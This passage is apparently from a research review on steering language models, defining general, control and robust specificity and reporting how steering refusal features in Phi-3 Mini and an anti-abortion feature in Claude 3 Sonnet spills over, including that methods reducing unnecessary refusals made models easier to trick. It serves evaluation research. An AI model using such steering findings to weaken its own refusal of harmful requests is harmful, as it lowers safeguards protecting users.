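Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity when assessing the side effects of steering. General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that it leaves closely related behaviour intact, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to stop refusing harmless ones. Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also stays intact under unusual conditions, such as prompts designed to trick the model. They measure each as the change in a score, $\Delta = m(\text{steered}) - m(\text{unsteered})$.

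In one study, all the methods tested for reducing unnecessary refusals made the models markedly easier to trick, including the one that explicitly protects justified refusals. An ordinary evaluation would have missed this. None of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks in the study's survey had tested robust specificity.

The same distinction applies to the side effects of dictionary features. At moderate strengths, the anti-abortion feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had general specificity but lacked control specificity, because steering it also changed answers on immigration. The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini lacked both at high strength. Steering made the model more resistant to attacks over several turns, but this measures whether the intended effect persists under attack. Robust specificity would require the model to keep answering harmless requests worded in unusual ways, which O'Brien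 and colleagues did not test.

A report should also give the steering strength relative to the feature's largest natural activation. In the experiments on four models, gradients predicted the direction of the steering effect for nearly all features when the strength equalled that activation. At five times that strength, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. Alongside the steering results, the report should include results from removing the feature where it naturally fires, and the same measurements for a random feature and for an ordinary steering vector aimed at the same behaviour.

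For Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature, the results from O'Brien and colleagues would fill only part of such a report. It would still be missing how often the feature fires on anything other than refusals and what happens when someone removes the feature.
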